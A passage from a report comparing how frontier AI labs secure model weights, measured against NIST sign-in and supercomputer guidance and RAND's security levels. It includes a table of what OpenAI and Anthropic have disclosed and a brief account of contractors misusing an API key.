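*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR lists protecting model weights as one of the elements they share. The policies mostly set out how much protection a model should get once it reaches a certain level of capability, so they are a poor guide to how employees log in today.

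Google DeepMind's framework, for example, recommends security levels that correspond roughly to RAND's. Meta's framework of February 2025 calls for limiting access to a high-risk model to a core research team, with protections against hacking and theft. Following either framework could lead a lab to use short-lived credentials, but neither sets a lifetime for them. NVIDIA, another of the 12, has disclosed more about its own cluster. The talk on Eos described earlier included a sample ticket with a ten-hour lifetime.

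### NIST's limits for people signing in

NIST's sign-in guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), define three levels of assurance. At each level, a service must limit how long a person can stay signed in, and NIST either recommends or requires a maximum.

| Level | Typical sign-in | Sign in again after at most | Sign in again after inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
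| 2 | Two factors | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| 3 | Phishing-resistant, with a key that can't leave its hardware | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended |

The guidelines are for US federal agencies' online services, but other organizations can adopt them. They cover sessions rather than SSH certificates, but the comparison is still useful. The 24-hour certificates at NERSC and on Roihu match the recommended maximum for level 2. Isambard-AI's 12-hour certificates match the maximum for level 3, but that level also requires the user to have the right kind of hardware key.

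An SSH session can outlast its certificate, so operators who want to follow NIST's limits would have to count the time from sign-in to the end of the last session.

NIST also warns services not to treat an access token as proof that the user is present, because access and refresh tokens can remain valid long after the user has left. This supports the earlier concern about renewing certificates silently for up to a year.

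### NIST's guidance for supercomputers

SP 800-223 (2024), NIST's guidance on high-performance computing security, divides a supercomputer into four zones for user access, management, computation and storage. Login nodes belong in the access zone and administrators' tools in the management zone. This division limits where a stolen credential works, however long the credential lasts. Isambard-AI's separate routes for researchers and administrators follow the same principle.

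NIST followed this in 2025 with a draft, SP 800-234, which adapts its general catalogue of security controls to supercomputers. The catalogue requires organizations to make users sign in again, end sessions and replace credentials, but lets each organization decide when. An agency could therefore comply by replacing credentials every day or every year, if it could justify the choice. The guidance on supercomputers is voluntary for private labs.

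### RAND's five levels

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the most capable attacker that each should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy targets.
3. Criminal groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

The levels are recommendations, and a lab can't reach one just by shortening the lifetime of its credentials. Expiring tokens might stop an opportunist who finds an old key in a public file, which is a level 2 problem. At level 3, the lab also has to guard against employees who are entitled to request new tokens, so it needs approval by a second person and limits on what one employee can copy. A capable state might steal the signing key or stay on the machine that receives new tokens, and expiry does little against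 either.

Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's level 3, despite the shared number. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, while ASL-3 excludes those who have or can request access to systems that process weights.

### What the two labs have disclosed

The table summarises the statements by OpenAI and Anthropic described above. A blank cell means that those statements don't give the information.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
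|---|---|---|
| Access to weights expires | Yes; duration not given (2024) | Yes; duration not given (2025) |
| More than one person approves access | Yes (2024) | Yes (2025 and 2026) |
| How often people sign in again | | Every hour for privileged cloud identities (2026) |
| Hardware security keys | | Yes (2025 and 2026) |
| Valid credentials refused outside approved networks | | Yes, for sensitive resources (2026) |
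| Lifetime of researchers' SSH credentials | | |
| Lifetime of training jobs' credentials | | |
| Standing access | Reduced; no figures (2026) | Reduced; no figures (2026) |
| Exceptions | Allowed, with other protections (2024) | Exist; the company was reducing them (2025) |
| Outside checks | Penetration test, SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 | Design audit, penetration tests, SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 |

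### Why the blanks prove little

A lab that doesn't publish a credential lifetime may still use short-lived credentials rather than static keys. Isambard-AI and CSCS publish their certificate lifetimes because thousands of outside researchers need to know when to sign in again. A lab can tell its employees on an internal page, so it doesn't have the same reason to publish the figure.

Publishing a control doesn't prove that the whole company uses it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights, so the controls on weights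 may have worked as described even though the contractors obtained a different kind of credential.

Labs also have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. OpenAI deliberately says little about how it detects intruders. A list of exceptions would be especially useful to a thief, because it would show which accounts have the weakest protection.

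The case for keeping lifetimes secret is weaker, because someone who steals an SSH certificate or a job's signed token can usually read its expiry time. A lab could publish the longest lifetime it allows for each type of credential, and the share of accounts with exceptions, without naming any account or system. An outside auditor could check the figures against the login records.
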